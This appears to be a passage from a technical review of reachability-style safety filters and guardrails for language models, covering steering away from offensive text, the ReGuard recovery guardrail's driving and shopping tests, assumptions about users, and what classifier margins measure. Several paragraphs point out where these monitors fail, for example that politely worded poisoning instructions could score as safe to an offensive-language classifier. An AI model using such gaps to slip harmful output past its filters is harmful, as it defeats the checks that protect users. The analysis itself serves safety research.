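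The paper defines the unsafe set as the states from which every sequence of such changes leads to offensive text. However, its trained value function assumes that no changes are made and that the model always picks the most likely next token. A negative value therefore marks a state that is, in the earlier terminology, lost under one policy. The paper calls a harmful completion from such a state inevitable, but its steering results show that it is not.

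Those results cover five language models and only prompts that had led to offensive responses without steering. Steering made 54% (Falcon-7B) to 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the responses inoffensive, compared with 12 to 48% for two earlier methods. The same classifier defined failure and scored the results, so they show that the steered text avoids what that classifier flags. Some of the text also became stranger. In one example, steering replaced a violent passage with an invitation to imagine being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

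As a detector, the network correctly classified 98% of offensive responses and 75% of inoffensive ones from the model Llama2-7b. On one set of test prompts, 14% of that model's responses were offensive. At that rate, about six in ten alarms would be false. The first correct alarm came on average between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the language model. A version trained only on the final outcome correctly classified more of the inoffensive responses, 84%, but gave its alarms later.

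The state is also incomplete. The next token depends on all the preceding text, but the network receives only one layer's activations for the latest token. These activations reflect the earlier text but may not contain everything that affects the continuation.

### Guardrails that recover

Most guardrails for language models block outputs that look unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that doing nothing can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle will cause a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about one billion parameters that learns when to intervene and what to do instead.

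In the driving test, each model read a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that knew the exact state. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. ReGuard's weakness was that it was overconfident, recognising only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail.

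They also trained a guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, and stopped the run if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at that point, and a real car would have kept moving. Adding a good recovery policy helped little because the warning came too late. A monitor that checks only ℓ also warns too late to avoid the wall.

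In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, while its untrained base model succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to conclude much from small differences.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model, when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in advance, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

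### Which texts are doomed?

Suppose a language model can end its response at any point, and an ended response never changes. Stopping then keeps the margin at its current value, so V is at least ℓ. Since V can never be greater than ℓ, the two are equal, and the unsafe set is just the failure set, as it would be for a vehicle with no braking distance.

With a stop action, no inoffensive text in Karnik and Bansal's setting is doomed, even if the current policy is certain to continue it with an insult. A program could also prevent the insult by running the classifier on each proposed token and stopping before the margin turns negative. An early warning lets the model change direction and still give a useful answer instead of breaking off mid-sentence.

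Stopping is not enough when the failure happens outside the text. If the child has already put the metal bowl in the microwave, it stays there when the model stops writing. In the shopping test, the doomed carts are easy to identify if only the total at checkout counts. The best policy is to remove the most expensive items. If the cart would still cost $60 after five removals, its value is -10 and it is doomed under every action. If it would cost $40, its value is 10, and only a poor choice of items can cause a failure. One of the untrained models failed this way, by removing items that were too cheap.

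### What limits the user?

An engineer can measure how strong the wind gets, but a user can type or do almost anything. If H(z) contains every possible action, the user can put metal in the microwave after any answer. V is then negative from the start, so the safe set is empty.

The designer therefore has to exclude some behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest, for example, assuming that users don't knowingly harm themselves. A warning about metal bowls then makes H(z) smaller, because the assumed bounds exclude a user who reads the warning and ignores it. The bounds on a physical disturbance, by contrast, don't usually depend on the controller's output. But if the designer assumes that users heed every warning, almost any dangerous answer counts as "safe" once it includes one.

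Bajcsy and Fisac also suggest using a language model to generate possible user responses. These samples mostly show what users are likely to do, but an attacker will look for a response the samples missed. Neither of the 2025 systems plans for a worst-case user. In Karnik and Bansal's tests, the user writes only the opening prompt, and in the advice test, the driver is a fixed language model with one of two personalities.

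### What does a classifier's margin measure?

For the vehicle, a margin of 5 means 5 m, but the classifier's margin for the blocks and the sweets has no unit. Its training loss is zero for any function that is at least δ on safe images and at most -δ on failures, including one that jumps abruptly between the two. The classifier therefore learns the sign of the margin but not how far away a failure is, so the filter thresholds of 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the sweets don't correspond to any distance or number of sweets.

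In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a loss term that makes the classifier's output change more gradually between safe and failed examples. They also measure how closely the output correlates with the true distance to an obstacle, which is possible only where such a distance exists.

For text, the margin is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the words so far are offensive. A text with a 10% probability has a margin of 0.4, and one more word can make the margin negative. The classifier learned from tweets to detect offensive language, so politely worded instructions for poisoning someone could have a margin close to the maximum.

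The size of the classifier's margin also affects the error from discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the margin is 0.45 until the text turns offensive. If the classifier then rates the text 95% likely to be offensive, the margin drops to -0.45, and the second update misses the failure from 69 or more tokens away, as in the earlier chain of states. If it rates the text only 60% likely to be offensive, the margin drops to -0.1, and the update misses the failure from 20 or more tokens away.

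Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by defining margins in terms of outcomes, so a threshold of 5 in the shop means $5 left in the budget. But they need a simulator that reports those outcomes reliably, and many of the tasks people give language-model agents have no such simulator.
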